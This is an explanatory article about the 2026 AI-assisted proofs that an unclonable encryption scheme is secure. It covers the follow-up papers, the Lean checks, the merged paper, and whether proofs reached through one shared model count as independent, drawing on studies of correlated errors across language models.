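Ragavan, Ananth and Sahai wanted one scheme with a full security proof, while the Lyon group was mapping a family of schemes. Much of the Lyon group's paper covers attacks, the older anticommuting scheme and methods that cannot work. A group that spreads its effort over so many questions may make less progress on each, whichever model it uses.

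The Lyon group also started earlier, about two months before Sol's general release, so it must have chosen many of its questions and methods without the model. The other teams could use Sol from the start and give it the central question.

The choice of method may have mattered as much as the model. The Lyon group extended the NPA calculations of 2024, and even Sol Ultra got stuck on such methods until Ragavan directed it towards spectral bounds. Nobody knows whether GPT-5.5 would have found the proof if given the same direction.

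The two successes do not show how often Sol Ultra succeeds. Other people may have given it the same question and got nothing, and they would have had little reason to publish.

A fair test would give several models the same prompt, many times each. *First AI solution on FrontierMath*, by the research organization Epoch AI, describes a similar test on a different open problem. GPT-5.4 Pro was the first model to solve it. Epoch AI then tried others in its own test system and found that Gemini 3.1 Pro, Opus 4.6 and the standard GPT-5.4 could all solve it at least some of the time, so access to GPT-5.4 Pro had not been essential.

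### Students and outsiders

Anne Broadbent found the July results convincing, but she told Scientific American that she had "a lot of questions about haves and have-nots." She added that the work AI can automate is the kind she would normally give to graduate students.

The first of these two separate worries is about who can use the best tools. A $100 monthly subscription costs $1,200 a year, which is small for a research group but a lot for many students. Three organizations supported Ragavan's access, so he did not have to find this money himself. A student at a university with fewer connections might not know whom to ask for similar support.

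Connections help researchers with more than getting money. Experienced collaborators gave Ragavan his start in the subject, and a talk reminded him of the problem. In the merged paper, Sahai thanks Fatih Kaleoglu, a co-author of several earlier papers, for patiently teaching him the subject during a visit to UCSB long ago. Even if everyone had the same model, not everyone would have had such teachers or known that the question was worth asking.

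Broadbent also worries about how students learn. In these three projects, AI worked out proofs, wrote first drafts and Lean code, proofread, and drafted a long technical appendix on symmetry. A supervisor might once have given several of these jobs to a student, partly to get them done and partly to train the student. If a model does them in an afternoon, a supervisor in a hurry may no longer give them to a student, even though the student would still benefit from the training.

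AI let Ragavan, a student, solve a problem he had failed to solve without it. But his earlier attempt probably helped him steer the agents, though he does not say so. A student who hands every hard problem to a model from the first year may find it harder to develop the judgement to steer one well.

Ananth told the magazine he was glad he was no longer a student and worried about current students. Ragavan is also uneasy, but more relaxed about it. He said that he did research in a completely different way than he had two months earlier, and that "you've just got to adapt and roll with that." Adapting is easier for a third-year student with a new result than for someone who is just starting or has no access to the best models.

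All three spoke within about a week of the submissions, and none offered data on how doctoral students are faring. Their remarks tell us what people close to the work expect, but don't establish whether students are learning less, publishing more or leaving the field.

One of Ananth's comments supports a more hopeful view of access. He said he had prepared himself for somebody else to get the same result, because everybody has access to ChatGPT. That access makes it harder for an expert to be first, but it also lets a capable person outside the main research centres try a problem without a large group or a famous adviser.

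An open problem that Epoch AI published in a collection for testing models gives some support to this view. Kevin Barreto and Liam Price were the first to get a solution from GPT-5.4 Pro, and they received the option to co-author any resulting paper. They did not need to have posed the problem themselves.

Unclonable encryption required more of its solvers, who had to choose the right security goal, notice if the model proved something weaker, and recognize a scheme that was already in the literature. All six researchers in the three groups had the background to do this. A newcomer with the same subscription could have obtained the same proof, but might not have known that it answered an important question or that Botteron had already published much of the construction.

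## Checks, follow-up papers and the merged paper, July to November 2026

Anne Broadbent and Andrea Coladangelo looked at the July proofs within about a week, and both told Scientific American that the results appeared convincing. They were well placed to judge, since Broadbent had helped create both the 2019 framework and the anticommuting scheme, and Coladangelo had helped break the scheme based on the parity of BB84 states. Experts can still miss a faulty step in an unfamiliar proof, so the computer checks are still useful.

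### What the Lean code covers

Ragavan released Lean code for his main proofs, which he had produced with Codex running GPT-5.6 Sol. Ananth and colleagues did the same for the merged paper, also using GPT-6 Astra, a newer OpenAI model.

In Lean, a program called the kernel checks every step of the finished proof and rejects any that does not follow, so it makes little difference that a model wrote the code. Lecture notes from MIT describe the kernel as the only component that anyone has to trust. Everything else, including code from a language model, counts as "untrusted search".

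| Claim | Ragavan's code | Merged paper's code |
|---|---|---|
| The recipient decrypts correctly | Yes | Yes |
| The bound on the attackers' winning probability | Yes | Yes |
| The same bound for Haar-measure encryption | Yes | Not claimed |
| Encryption and decryption are efficient | No | No |
| Long messages and reusable keys | No | Not claimed |
| Copy-protection and obfuscation | Not claimed | No |

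The missing proof of efficiency is the least worrying gap. For each qubit, Alice prepares |0⟩ or |1⟩ and applies at most two standard gates, and the recipient makes at most one measurement, so the work grows in proportion to n. The other gaps are harder to fill. Ragavan's extension to long messages and reusable keys depends on a separate paper by Bartusek and Goldin, and the merged paper's consequences for copy-protection depend on two papers from 2024. Someone would have to formalize those papers too before a computer could check the whole argument.

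Lean confirms that a proof establishes the statement in the code, but not that this statement is the one cryptographers care about. Succinct, a company that used Claude models to formalize a different cryptography paper, warns that the match has no formal guarantee and that people have to audit it.

For unclonable encryption, a reader should check that the code lets Bob and Charlie share any entangled state, puts no limit on the size of their systems, gives both of them the key, and counts a win only if both are right. If the definition left out entanglement, Lean would accept a much easier theorem that would not solve the open problem. A reader should also check that nobody has added an unproved axiom. This takes far less work than checking the proof, because the definitions and the final statement are short. In both repositories, the definition of unclonable encryption for one bit is separate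 from the particular scheme, so other researchers can reuse it for their own schemes and have a reason to examine it.

### Messages of any length

The July theorem protects one bit, and Ragavan's extension to long messages needs a computational assumption. About a week after the submissions, *Statistically secure uncloneable encryption of arbitrary messages* (Bhattacharyya, Broadbent and Culf, 2026) showed that secure encryption of long messages needs no such assumption if Alice uses each key only once.

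Their scheme uses Clifford operations, which turn every Pauli operator into another Pauli operator, up to a sign. Alice writes her m-bit message into m qubits as |0⟩s and |1⟩s, adds n − m completely random qubits, and applies a random Clifford operation to all n of them. The key specifies the operation, so the recipient can undo it and read the first m qubits. For a one-bit message this is essentially the Pauli scheme, because the operation turns a Z measurement on the first qubit into a measurement of a random non-identity Pauli operator. With longer messages, the operation spreads each bit over the whole ciphertext, so the cloner can no longer give half of the message to each receiver.

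Bhattacharyya and colleagues prove security by reducing the long-message game to the one-bit game. The attackers choose two messages, but their choice doesn't matter because Alice's operation is uniformly random and some Clifford operation turns any two messages into 00…00 and 00…01, which differ only in the last bit.

The rest of the argument resembles the one that transferred Ragavan's bound to Haar-measure encryption. Attackers of the one-bit scheme on n − m + 1 qubits add m − 1 qubits in state |0⟩ and apply a random Clifford operation they agreed on beforehand. The result has the same distribution as a long-message ciphertext, so any attack on long messages works equally well against the one-bit scheme.

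The attackers therefore win with probability at most ½ + ½ · 2^(−(n−m+1)/2). For a 100-bit message, 137 qubits are enough to keep their advantage below one in a million. Up to a constant factor, this upper bound matches the lower bound that Broadbent, Culf and Rochette proved in 2025.

Bhattacharyya and colleagues also shortened Ananth and Sahai's proof and extended it to keys that are not equally likely or not orthogonal. They define the *overlap* of a set of keys as the average of |Tr(PP′)| over two independently drawn keys P and P′, and prove that the attackers win with probability at most ½ + ½√(overlap). For K equally likely Pauli keys, the overlap is 2ⁿ/K, and the bound becomes the July formula.

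They also improved the July bound for small numbers of qubits. They first let Alice also draw the identity as a key, which gives a simple bound. They then subtracted the rounds in which she draws it, because the attackers can always win those. With one qubit, the limit on the attackers' winning probability falls from 0.908 to 0.805, close to the true maximum of 0.789. With two qubits, it falls from 0.758 to 0.733.

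According to a footnote, the three did this work without any AI tools. Within about a week, they had shortened and extended a proof that a model had found, which required working through the argument themselves. Their paper is therefore better evidence for the July result than Broadbent's comment to the magazine.

### From guessing one bit to recovering a whole string

The July papers and the long-message extension prove security directly for particular schemes. Researchers had also hoped for a general way to convert any scheme with search security, where Bob and Charlie cannot both recover a long random string, into one that hides a single bit.

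Ordinary cryptography has had such a conversion, the Goldreich–Levin theorem, since 1989. Let s be a hidden string of n bits, and let r be a *mask* that selects a random subset of its positions. Anyone who can guess the parity of the selected bits noticeably better than chance can recover all of s with noticeable probability. So if s is hard to recover, the parity of the selected bits can be used to hide a bit.

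The quantum version needs only one run of the guessing procedure. The guesser prepares all 2ⁿ masks in superposition, and the procedure flips the sign of each branch where its guess is 1. If every guess is right, Hadamard operations on the mask qubits turn this pattern of signs into s.

The difficulty arises with two receivers, Bob and Charlie, who learn the same mask because it is part of the key in the encryption game. If they run the quantum procedure separately, each has his own superposition of masks, and the usual analysis applies only to attackers who also do well with two unrelated masks. Some attacks need a common mask, and the plain method can fail completely on them. Several groups had stated the missing theorem as a conjecture. Ananth, Kaleoglu and Yuen, whose scheme needed quantum keys, had identified it as the only result they lacked for a version with classical keys.

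In August, Coladangelo, Liu and Xie (2026) proved in *Unclonable encryption from BB84 states* that if Bob and Charlie can both guess the parity with probability ½ + ½Δ, they can also both recover the whole string with probability at least Δ⁴. For example, attackers who win the one-bit game 55% of the time (Δ = 0.1) could recover the string with probability at least 1 in 10,000. A search-secure scheme with a long enough string prevents this, so it also prevents attackers from winning the one-bit game 55% of the time.

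The proof adapts the filter F, which Ananth and Sahai used to reduce the weight of states where Bob and Charlie often disagree. In the July proof, F is a mathematical device that no player applies. In the new proof, the receivers can carry out a version of it as part of their procedure for recovering the string. If the attackers know a lower bound on Δ, this procedure runs in time polynomial in the inverse of that bound and in the running time of their original attack. The theorem therefore also applies to schemes that are secure only against efficient attackers.

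### A random mask for BB84 states

The conversion repairs the BB84 approach. In the plain parity scheme, the cloner could measure YY on pairs of qubits without disturbing the parity of all the bits. The repaired scheme uses the parity of a random subset instead.

1. Alice draws three random n-bit strings: s, the mask r, and θ, which determines the encodings. The key consists of r and θ.
2. She encodes each bit of s in one qubit, as |0⟩ or |1⟩ if the matching bit of θ is 0, and as |+⟩ or |−⟩ if it is 1.
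3. She adds her message bit to the parity of s under the mask, and sends the result as an ordinary bit along with the qubits.
4. The recipient uses θ to read s from the qubits, computes the parity under r, and removes it from the ordinary bit.

The cloner has to act before he knows the mask. If the mask selects only one qubit of a pair, the recipient needs the outcome of X or Z on that qubit alone, and measuring YY on the pair makes this outcome random. The old attack therefore no longer works in general, and the theorem covers all other attacks. The chance that both receivers recover s is at most 0.854ⁿ, and Δ is at most the fourth root of that. The attackers therefore win with probability at most about ½ + ½ · 0.961ⁿ. This settles the conjecture that the same three researchers left open in 2025.

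Coladangelo and colleagues expect the true limit to be much lower. Numerical evidence suggests that it is ½ + ½ · 0.854ⁿ and that the general conversion accounts for the difference.

The three researchers put both July papers into their prompt and asked GPT-5.6 Ultra to prove the security of a scheme that uses only BB84 states. It returned a correct proof. They then asked for a different proof, based on a two-party version of the Goldreich–Levin theorem, and the model found that as well. Coladangelo and colleagues write in their abstract that this took "a few interactions". They call the reduction "quite magical" and report spending considerable time working out why it works. They now think that explaining proofs found by AI will be part of a researcher's job.

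### A second reduction at almost the same time

Ananth (2026) published a similar theorem at almost the same time, in *Non-Local Search-to-Decision over F2, and More*. If Bob and Charlie can both recover the string with probability at most p, then they can both guess its parity with probability at most ½ + 5p^(1/22). The 22nd root makes this bound much weaker than the other theorem's. If attackers win the one-bit game 55% of the time, Ananth's theorem guarantees only a 10⁻⁴⁴ chance of recovering the string, compared with 10⁻⁴ under the other theorem. Both theorems show that the advantage is negligible whenever p is, but they lead to very different ciphertext sizes.

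| Scheme and source of the bound | Qubits for an advantage below one in a million |
|---|---|
| Pauli scheme, July theorem | 38 |
| Masked BB84 states, if the numerical evidence is right | 83 |
| Masked BB84 states, Coladangelo and colleagues | 332 |
| Masked BB84 states, Ananth | 2,144 |

Ananth splits Bob and Charlie's shared state into four parts, without using the filter. The parts are defined by whether each receiver does noticeably better than guessing. The part where both do well must be small, because otherwise both could recover the string. In each of the other three, at least one receiver does little better than guessing, so none of these parts alone can raise the joint success rate much above ½.

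That leaves interference between the part where only Bob does well and the part where only Charlie does. The 2021 attack on deterministic encryption got its advantage from this kind of interference. Ananth shows that if the interference were strong here, the receivers could again use it to recover the string.

He also extends the theorem from bits to larger finite fields, where each entry of the string has q possible values, but the result is weaker there. For q around 1,000, it limits the probability of joint success to about 0.6 when the string is hard to recover, although blind guessing succeeds only once in 1,000 attempts. For q up to 216, it gives no limit.

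Ananth used GPT-5.6 Sol Pro and Codex at its ultra setting. He says that all the technical ideas came from the tools, that he then polished them over several rounds, and that he wrote most of the first ten pages himself. He notes that one step works but did not seem natural to him.

Each of the two papers describes the other as concurrent and independent. Coladangelo and colleagues write that Ananth's paper appeared one day after the first version of theirs. They probably mean the arXiv dates, because ePrint received both papers on 19 August and gave Ananth's the lower number. In the merged paper, Ananth and colleagues list both papers as subsequent work, although only Coladangelo and colleagues adapt the July proof.

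### Copy-protection and senders without quantum equipment

Another August paper is about programs and decryption keys that users can use but not copy. A television company might give each subscriber a quantum decryption key and broadcast the same encrypted signal to everyone. Two pirates who split one key would both receive that signal, so a security proof has to cover two attackers who get the same challenge. Earlier proofs for general programs in the plain model covered only independent challenges.

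Behera, Cakan and Goyal (2026) closed this gap with *Decisional Monogamy-of-Entanglement for Coset States and Applications to Unclonable Cryptography*. They could not simply build on the Pauli or BB84 states, because a user can test whether such a state is the right one by running the copy-protected program and looking at its output. Anyone with such a test can use it to learn the state and then copy it.

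Behera and colleagues instead used coset states, superpositions over a shifted subspace of bit strings. They proved that Bob and Charlie cannot both predict a certain bit of information about the state with more than an exponentially small advantage. To protect programs, they also need computational assumptions, including indistinguishability obfuscation. This scrambles ordinary programs so that any two with the same size and behaviour look alike. They can protect, for example, a program that recognizes a single secret password.

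In October, *The Entire Quantum Computer on a Classical Leash* (2026) presented a general method for replacing quantum communication with ordinary messages and applied it to unclonable encryption. Alice can then encrypt with an ordinary computer by directing someone else's quantum computer to prepare the ciphertext, and she doesn't need to know which state it produces. The scheme is no longer secure against attackers with unlimited computing power, because its security assumes that quantum computers can't efficiently solve learning with errors, the problem of solving linear equations with small random errors.

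### The merged paper

The merged paper keeps the title and ePrint entry of Ananth and Sahai's July paper. The current version, dated 17 November, lists Ananth, Ragavan and Sahai as authors.

The merged paper combines Ragavan's key set with Ananth and Sahai's way of ending the proof. It leaves out Ragavan's section on Haar-measure encryption and his corollary on reusable keys.

The last part of the proof is simpler in the merged paper than in Ragavan's July version. Ragavan needed a separate lemma, with its own section, to turn a bound on a product of operators into a bound on a sum. His version of the filter, (D + δI)⁻¹, could stretch vectors by a factor of up to 1/δ, which weakened the product bound by the same factor, so he had to choose δ to balance this loss against the rest of the argument. The merged paper's filter never stretches a vector, so the product bound carries over unchanged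 and the final step is a short calculation.

Ananth and colleagues also explain why an older technique could not have worked. Marco Tomamichel and colleagues developed it in 2013, and Broadbent and Lord used it to prove search security. It bounds an average of projections using the products of pairs. For the Pauli scheme, even if Bob and Charlie always answer 0, the product of the projections for two keys has norm 1 if the keys commute and 1/√2 if they anticommute. The technique therefore cannot prove an upper bound below about 0.707 on the attackers' winning probability.

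The merged paper lists two consequences for protecting software. Both assume quantum state indistinguishability obfuscation, which scrambles quantum implementations of ordinary functions. They also assume one-way functions that resist quantum computers and never give the same output for two different inputs.

The first consequence is copy-protection for *search-puncturable* programs. A programmer can damage such a program at one chosen input without changing its behaviour elsewhere, and the damaged version does not help an efficient attacker find a valid output for that input. In 2024, Coladangelo and Sam Gunn showed how to protect these programs, assuming that unclonable encryption exists. The July theorem removes that assumption. An efficient attacker then has only a negligible chance of turning one protected program into two separate ones that both give valid outputs for the same random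 input. The method needs unclonable encryption for long messages, which either the new Clifford scheme or earlier ways of extending a one-bit scheme can provide.

The second is unclonable puncturable obfuscation, a general tool for building copy-protected programs. The attacker splits a scrambled program between Bob and Charlie, who then learn the same random input. Each must decide whether the program is the original or one that behaves differently at that input, and the chance that both are right is only negligibly above 1/2. Ananth and Amit Behera had derived this tool in 2024 from the same kind of obfuscation, one-way functions and unclonable encryption of single bits. Again, the assumption about unclonable encryption is no longer needed, while the other two remain.

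UCSB wrote that the two teams had discussed combining their papers for a possible conference submission. ePrint still lists the merged version as a preprint and names no conference.

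## Whether two results from the same model are independent

Ragavan calls Ananth and Sahai's result concurrent and independent work, and in the merged paper Ananth and colleagues use the same words for the teams' conversations with the model. "Independent" can mean that the teams had no contact, that their ideas came from separate sources, or that each result is separate evidence for the theorem. According to the public record, the teams had no contact until both had their proofs. It is much less clear that their ideas came from separate sources, and the second paper adds little evidence that the theorem is true.

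### Contact between the teams

According to UCSB, the teams were "working separately from the same talk and the same AI model." Yao-Ting Lin, who knew both sides, noticed the overlap only when both proofs were finished, and nobody has disputed this account. The model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, don't change from one conversation to the next, so nothing Ragavan typed could have reached Ananth and Sahai through the model.

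This applies only to the original work. In the 28 July version of his paper, Ragavan thanks Ananth and Sahai for helpful discussions, so the teams were in touch by then.

Contact was harder to exclude in some other cases from 2026, including the uniform Turán tetrahedron problem, which asks how many triples of points an evenly spread collection can contain before it must include all four triples from some set of four points. According to *Solution of uniform Turán's Tetrahedron Problem* (2026), one of its authors told another mathematician on 18 August that the group had a computer-assisted proof. The other mathematician had been working on the problem separately and already planned to give his strategies to a language model. ChatGPT-5.6 failed to complete his proof, but ChatGPT-6 succeeded on 6 September, two days after its release.

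The two proofs take different approaches, and both papers give the same account of the contact. But the second mathematician had learned that a proof existed, which is useful to know when looking for one. OpenAI told its own model to assume that a proof existed in the prompt for the cycle double cover problem.

A dispute arose over the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. In September, OpenAI announced a proof that their solutions can break down in finite time, just after Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had announced results on closely related equations. Scientific American reports that Buckmaster accused OpenAI of finding out about the pair's progress and adopting their method. OpenAI says that it began work on 1 September and that about 10,000 agents reached the result in some 88 hours, according to The Next Web. Ragavan, Ananth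 and Sahai had no such dispute and later merged their papers.

Once a result is public, later work can hardly be independent of it. A few days after the young mathematician Stadlmann published a proof about the gaps between prime numbers, several AI companies announced numerically stronger results. Terence Tao was relieved that she had published before the problem was "contaminated", according to Mint's *Learning on the job is crucial for certain professions*.

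### The older study of simultaneous discovery

Researchers reached the same results at the same time long before they had AI. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed nearly 150 discoveries and inventions that more than one person had made independently. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* gives classic examples, including Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace, who both arrived at natural selection, and Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray, who submitted patent applications for the telephone almost simultaneously.

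In *Singletons and multiples in scientific discovery* (1961), the sociologist Robert Merton argued that "multiples", discoveries made independently by more than one person, are the normal case, and that a discovery made only once is the exception that needs explaining. For instance, many of Henry Cavendish's discoveries remained unknown after his death until other people made them again, according to the University of Turku blog post *Classics in Historiography of Science*. If several people can make the same discovery, the genius of any one of them cannot explain it.

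Most discoveries are credited to one person. Merton explained this by arguing that publication usually stops other researchers working on the same problem before they finish. Brooke, writing in the *London Review of Books*, finds one of Merton's arguments for this among the more plausible, namely that scientists worry about priority because they expect somebody else to make the same discovery soon.

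In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (Merton, 1963), he described when discoveries become "virtually inevitable". The necessary knowledge and tools must have accumulated, and enough investigators must have turned their attention to the problem. (Merton also noted, with some impatience, that scholars kept rediscovering this very idea without taking it any further.)

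The circumstances in July 2026 fit the description well. The 2024 paper on anticommuting keys had supplied most of the scheme, OpenAI had just released a more capable tool, and the Simons talk had drawn attention to the question. Broadbent told Scientific American that "in hindsight, this was an obvious thing to look into." She said that the literature was full of conjectures and schemes, and that it felt as though the field had handed the model the problem "on a silver platter".

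The Lyon group's work supports this explanation for the scheme. The group had the idea of using any set of Pauli operators before OpenAI released Sol, so a shared model isn't needed to explain the choice of keys. A shared model could still explain the proof, because no one has reported finding it without Sol.

Merton's theory also sets a reasonable standard for independence. The people on Ogburn and Thomas's list shared much of their knowledge and many of their tools with their rivals. If that ruled out independence, few cases would be left on the list.

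### What a shared model adds

In the older cases, each discoverer still had to come up with the idea. Two astronomers can see the same comet through a telescope, but they have to develop the theory and write the paper themselves. In July, the same model proposed the construction and most of the proof to both teams, so one could also say that the idea came from a single source and both teams reached it by asking the right question.

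The model also gives every user much the same background in the literature. In May 2026, the mathematician Melanie Matchett Wood raised a related concern about another AI proof in a comment quoted on Slashdot (2026). She wrote that if a person leaves out earlier work, colleagues assume that the person did not know it and had the ideas independently, but ChatGPT is "in some sense 'familiar'" with all of it. If the model took the July scheme from the 2024 paper, both teams got the idea from that paper.

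A shared model also affects when results appear. In Merton's account, knowledge and tools accumulate gradually, but a new model becomes available to all its users at once. Problems that were slightly too hard for the previous version are then likely to be solved at around the same time. The tetrahedron proof came two days after the release of ChatGPT-6, and the encryption proofs came two weeks after the general release of Sol.

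It is hard to say how much of the resemblance between the two proofs comes from the model. Marin Ivezic, who founded a quantum consulting firm, points out in *When Two Cryptographers Independently Confirm a Break, Ask Which Model They Used* (2026) that Ragavan's hand-steered rounds and the harness-based approach led to the same proof strategy, even though they were about as different as two serious workflows can be. He concludes that different workflows are not enough to establish independence, but concedes that both would also reach the same strategy if the problem had one natural solution.

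The details of the proofs may help to separate these explanations. An unusual step shared by both papers is better evidence of a common source than a step anyone would take, which the problem itself may explain. Both papers rewrite the game with entangled pairs, but this was standard practice, so the similarity is weak evidence. Both also use the filter F, which gives less weight to states where Bob and Charlie often disagree. This choice is much less obvious, and it is the best reason to think that the model influenced the proofs.

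However, the teams proved the central product bound in two different ways. The two August papers on recovering a string from guesses of its parity also make very different arguments, though both relied on versions of GPT-5.6. Only Coladangelo's team is known to have put the July papers into its prompt, and only its proof uses a version of the filter. So the same model doesn't always produce the same proof, and what people put into the prompt probably affects the proof.

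*Majority-of-Three is Optimal* (2026), a learning theory paper, shows how much a prompt can matter. In informal tests in June 2026, after a proof had already been found, neither GPT-5.5 Pro nor Claude Opus 4.8 solved the problem without hints. The paper also describes giving GPT-5.5 Pro an outline of hints and removing them one at a time to see which it needed to recover the main steps in at least some runs. A person who supplies the right hint contributes something that another user of the same model may lack. Ragavan's push for spectral bounds may have been such a hint.

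Other pairs of results from 2026 resemble each other less:

- On 23 November, Anthropic and OpenAI published proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a 1979 conjecture that certain easily defined polynomials have no efficient method of calculation. RBC-Ukraine's *Прорив після 47 років пошуків* puts the gap at about six hours. Each company used its own model, and the approaches differ.
- Two papers disproved the undirected multiple-unicast conjecture, which says that mixing messages inside a network never beats simply routing them when all links work in both directions. GPT-5.5 Pro found one counterexample, according to *From Formulation to Articulation* (2026), and the other uses a different construction.
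- Brunck, Hertrich and colleagues (2026), in *Two ReLU Layers is All You Need*, proved that two hidden layers are enough to reproduce exactly any neural network of a common type. They used Claude Opus 5.5 and other models. Two other papers reached the same conclusion at about the same time, with similar constructions but different analysis.

Of these pairs, the July pair has the most similar proofs and is the only one in which both sides are known to have used the same model. Sharing a model may have made the proofs more alike, but there are too few cases to be sure, and some of the problems can be solved in more ways than others. A better test would be to give the encryption problem to models from several companies, with no exposure to the July papers, and check whether their proofs also used the filter. Nobody has reported doing this.

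### How alike the outputs of language models are

Most research on similarity between AI outputs is about writing. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) tested more than 70 models on 100 open-ended questions. Single models often repeated themselves, and different models gave strikingly similar answers, sometimes sharing whole phrases. In the best-known example, 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time, and the researchers reported that the answers formed two main clusters, one describing time as a river and the other as a weaver.

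Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, tested that conclusion with 15 newer models and 12 topics. For time, 80.5% of the 750 answers mentioned a river, but the rest used many other images, and time was one of the least varied topics. They also objected that the original study had compared answers to the same question with answers to unrelated questions, which are bound to differ. Of the pairs of answers that expressed different ideas about the same question, 20% to 32% still exceeded the study's main similarity threshold. The original pairs exceeded it two to three times as often, so some of the effect remained.

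Neither study measured how similar people's answers to these questions would be, which also makes the findings hard to apply to proofs. No metaphor is the correct one, so if most models choose a river, that reflects a habit, whereas two correct proofs of a theorem may resemble each other because few arguments work. However, Schaeffer and colleagues could make the answers more varied just by changing the prompt, and that does seem relevant. Ragavan asked his agents for a range of approaches at the start, which might have made them less likely to default to the approach the model usually takes.

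Two models can agree on a correct answer because it is correct, so shared errors are better evidence that the models are not independent. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often pairs of models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. The rates were well above chance. They were higher for models from the same company, and for more accurate models even when they came from different companies.

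*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a similar pattern in forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. If one of them was too optimistic about an event, the others usually were too. When models share errors, their majority answer can be less accurate than the best single model's. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that the majority of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions and the best single model on 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4%.

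| Study | What it compared | Similarity | Reference value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, first set | 71 models, 14,042 multiple-choice questions | Same wrong answer in 60% of joint errors | 33% with random choice |
| Kim and colleagues, second set | 349 models, 12,032 multiple-choice questions | Same wrong answer in 42% of joint errors | 13% with random choice |
| *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* | Multiple-choice questions on law | Same wrong answer 87% of the time | None given |
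| *The Oracle's Fingerprint* | 3 models, 568 forecasting questions | Average error correlation of 0.77 | 0.1 to 0.3 among people |

Multiple-choice tests exaggerate the problem in one respect. A well-designed wrong option attracts people and models alike, so two models can both choose it without having anything else in common. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) therefore argues for comparing raw agreement with how tempting the particular wrong answer is. A proof has no list of options and can fail at any step, so two proofs would be less likely to contain the same error by accident. But mathematics has tempting mistakes too, such as relying on a plausible but false lemma.

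### An experiment with Euclid

The closest evidence on proofs comes from Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *AI has its own style in mathematical proving*. They had models prove all 465 propositions of Euclid's *Elements* in order, using only definitions, postulates and earlier propositions. Claude Opus 4.6 did this three times, and Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra once each. The models did not receive Euclid's own proofs or one another's.

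To compare two proofs, Li and colleagues divided the number of earlier results that both cite by the number that at least one cites. The average was about 0.68 for two runs of Opus, and about 0.37 for an Opus proof and the proof in Thomas Heath's English translation of Euclid. About 40% of the models' citations were to definitions, postulates and other starting points, compared with 13% in Heath.

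Changing the model can also change the proof. GPT-6 Astra took a genuinely different route from Heath's in 161 proofs, but Fable 5.1 did so in only 34. Both July teams used Sol, so they could not have discovered this effect.

The errors in the three Opus runs do not look entirely independent. Human experts confirmed 26 faulty proofs across the runs. No proposition went wrong in all three, and Li and colleagues conclude that the errors were incidental. But their counts imply that four propositions went wrong in two of the runs, compared with an average of about 0.5 if the errors had fallen at random. The numbers are small, and the longer and harder propositions caused more errors, which may be enough to explain the excess.

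The study is limited as evidence about the July proofs. Its only human proofs are Euclid's, so nobody knows how much two human mathematicians' proofs would have overlapped under the same rules. The models had also very likely seen the *Elements* in training, whereas Sol could not have seen a proof of the encryption theorem because none existed. The experiment does support the modest claim that two runs of one model tend to draw on the same material but can still produce different arguments.

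### How surprising the overlap was

Ananth had expected that somebody else might get the same result, since everybody has access to ChatGPT. A calculation with invented numbers shows why that was reasonable. Suppose that 20 people hear a talk, each gives the problem to the same model, and each attempt has a 30% chance of success. The chance that all 20 fail is 0.7²⁰, or about 0.1%, and the chance that exactly one succeeds is 20 × 0.3 × 0.7¹⁹, or about 0.7%. So the chance that at least two succeed is about 99%, and on average six would.

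The result depends heavily on the two invented numbers:

| People who try | Chance that each succeeds | Average number of successes | Chance of at least two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 30% | 6 | 99% |
| 20 | 10% | 2 | 61% |
| 20 | 3% | 0.6 | 12% |
| 100 | 3% | 3 | 81% |

The calculation also assumes that the attempts are independent, which is the point in question. Suppose instead that there is a 30% chance that the model can solve the problem, and that everyone who tries succeeds if it can and fails if it can't. Each person's chance is still 30%, but the chance of at least two successes drops from 99% to 30%. The true figure is presumably between these extremes, because success depends partly on how hard the problem is for the model and partly on luck and how each person steers the model.

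These figures concern whether two people succeed, not whether they do so on the same day. Two teams that submit at random times within the same two weeks have about a 2% chance of submitting within three hours and 18 minutes of each other. With six teams, the chance that at least two submit that close together is about 26%. The shared talk and release date explain why both papers came in the same month, but the gap of only a few hours was mostly luck.

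No public count exists of how many people at the talk tried the problem with Sol, or of how many others tried it without having heard the talk. Terence Tao has warned that negative results rarely get published while successes go viral, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem*. The same article describes a database of AI attempts on problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, where only 1% to 2% of attempts succeeded.

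*FrontierMath Erdős*, a later test by Adamczewski and Bloom, used a fixed set of problems, so its failures are visible. It gave five AI systems 68 open Erdős problems, with a budget of $300 for each problem, and GPT-6 Astra solved 3% of them. This is far below the 30% in the example, but it measures how many hard problems a system could solve on its own. The example needs the success rate of experts who repeatedly try one problem, and Broadbent's remark suggests that the quantum encryption problem was ready to be solved.

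### Whether a second proof adds evidence

Two people who check a claim separately are likely to miss different things, which makes their agreement valuable. In Ivezic's example, Yilei Chen posted a quantum algorithm in April 2024 that threatened the encryption methods governments were about to standardize. Eight days later, Chen announced that Hongxun Wu and Thomas Vidick had independently found the same bug. Wu and Vidick had surely read much of the same literature, but each had done his own reasoning.

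If both checkers rely on one model, they may share a blind spot without knowing it. Ivezic calls this common-cause error. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one in ten AI proofs contains a serious mistake. If the mistakes in two proofs are unrelated, both proofs will be wrong in one case in 100. If the mistakes are as correlated as the errors in the forecasting study, both will be wrong in about eight cases in 100, so the second proof removes only about a fifth of the risk.

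Having two papers on the July theorem helps with the product bound, because a mistake in one team's proof would not have invalidated the other's. But the rest of the argument is essentially the same in both papers, so a gap there would have affected both, and having two papers would not have revealed it.

TechRadar's *Claude may have cracked a $1 million math problem* describes two proofs of the Riemann hypothesis released hours apart in November 2026. Alpöge released the first, which he had found with Claude, and it passed extensive computer checks. The mathematician Ravi Vakil released the second, by Alessandro Masullo, who had not used AI. Several people, with help from AI, found potential problems in Masullo's proof. The two proofs reached the same conclusion on the same day, but this agreement did not support either argument.

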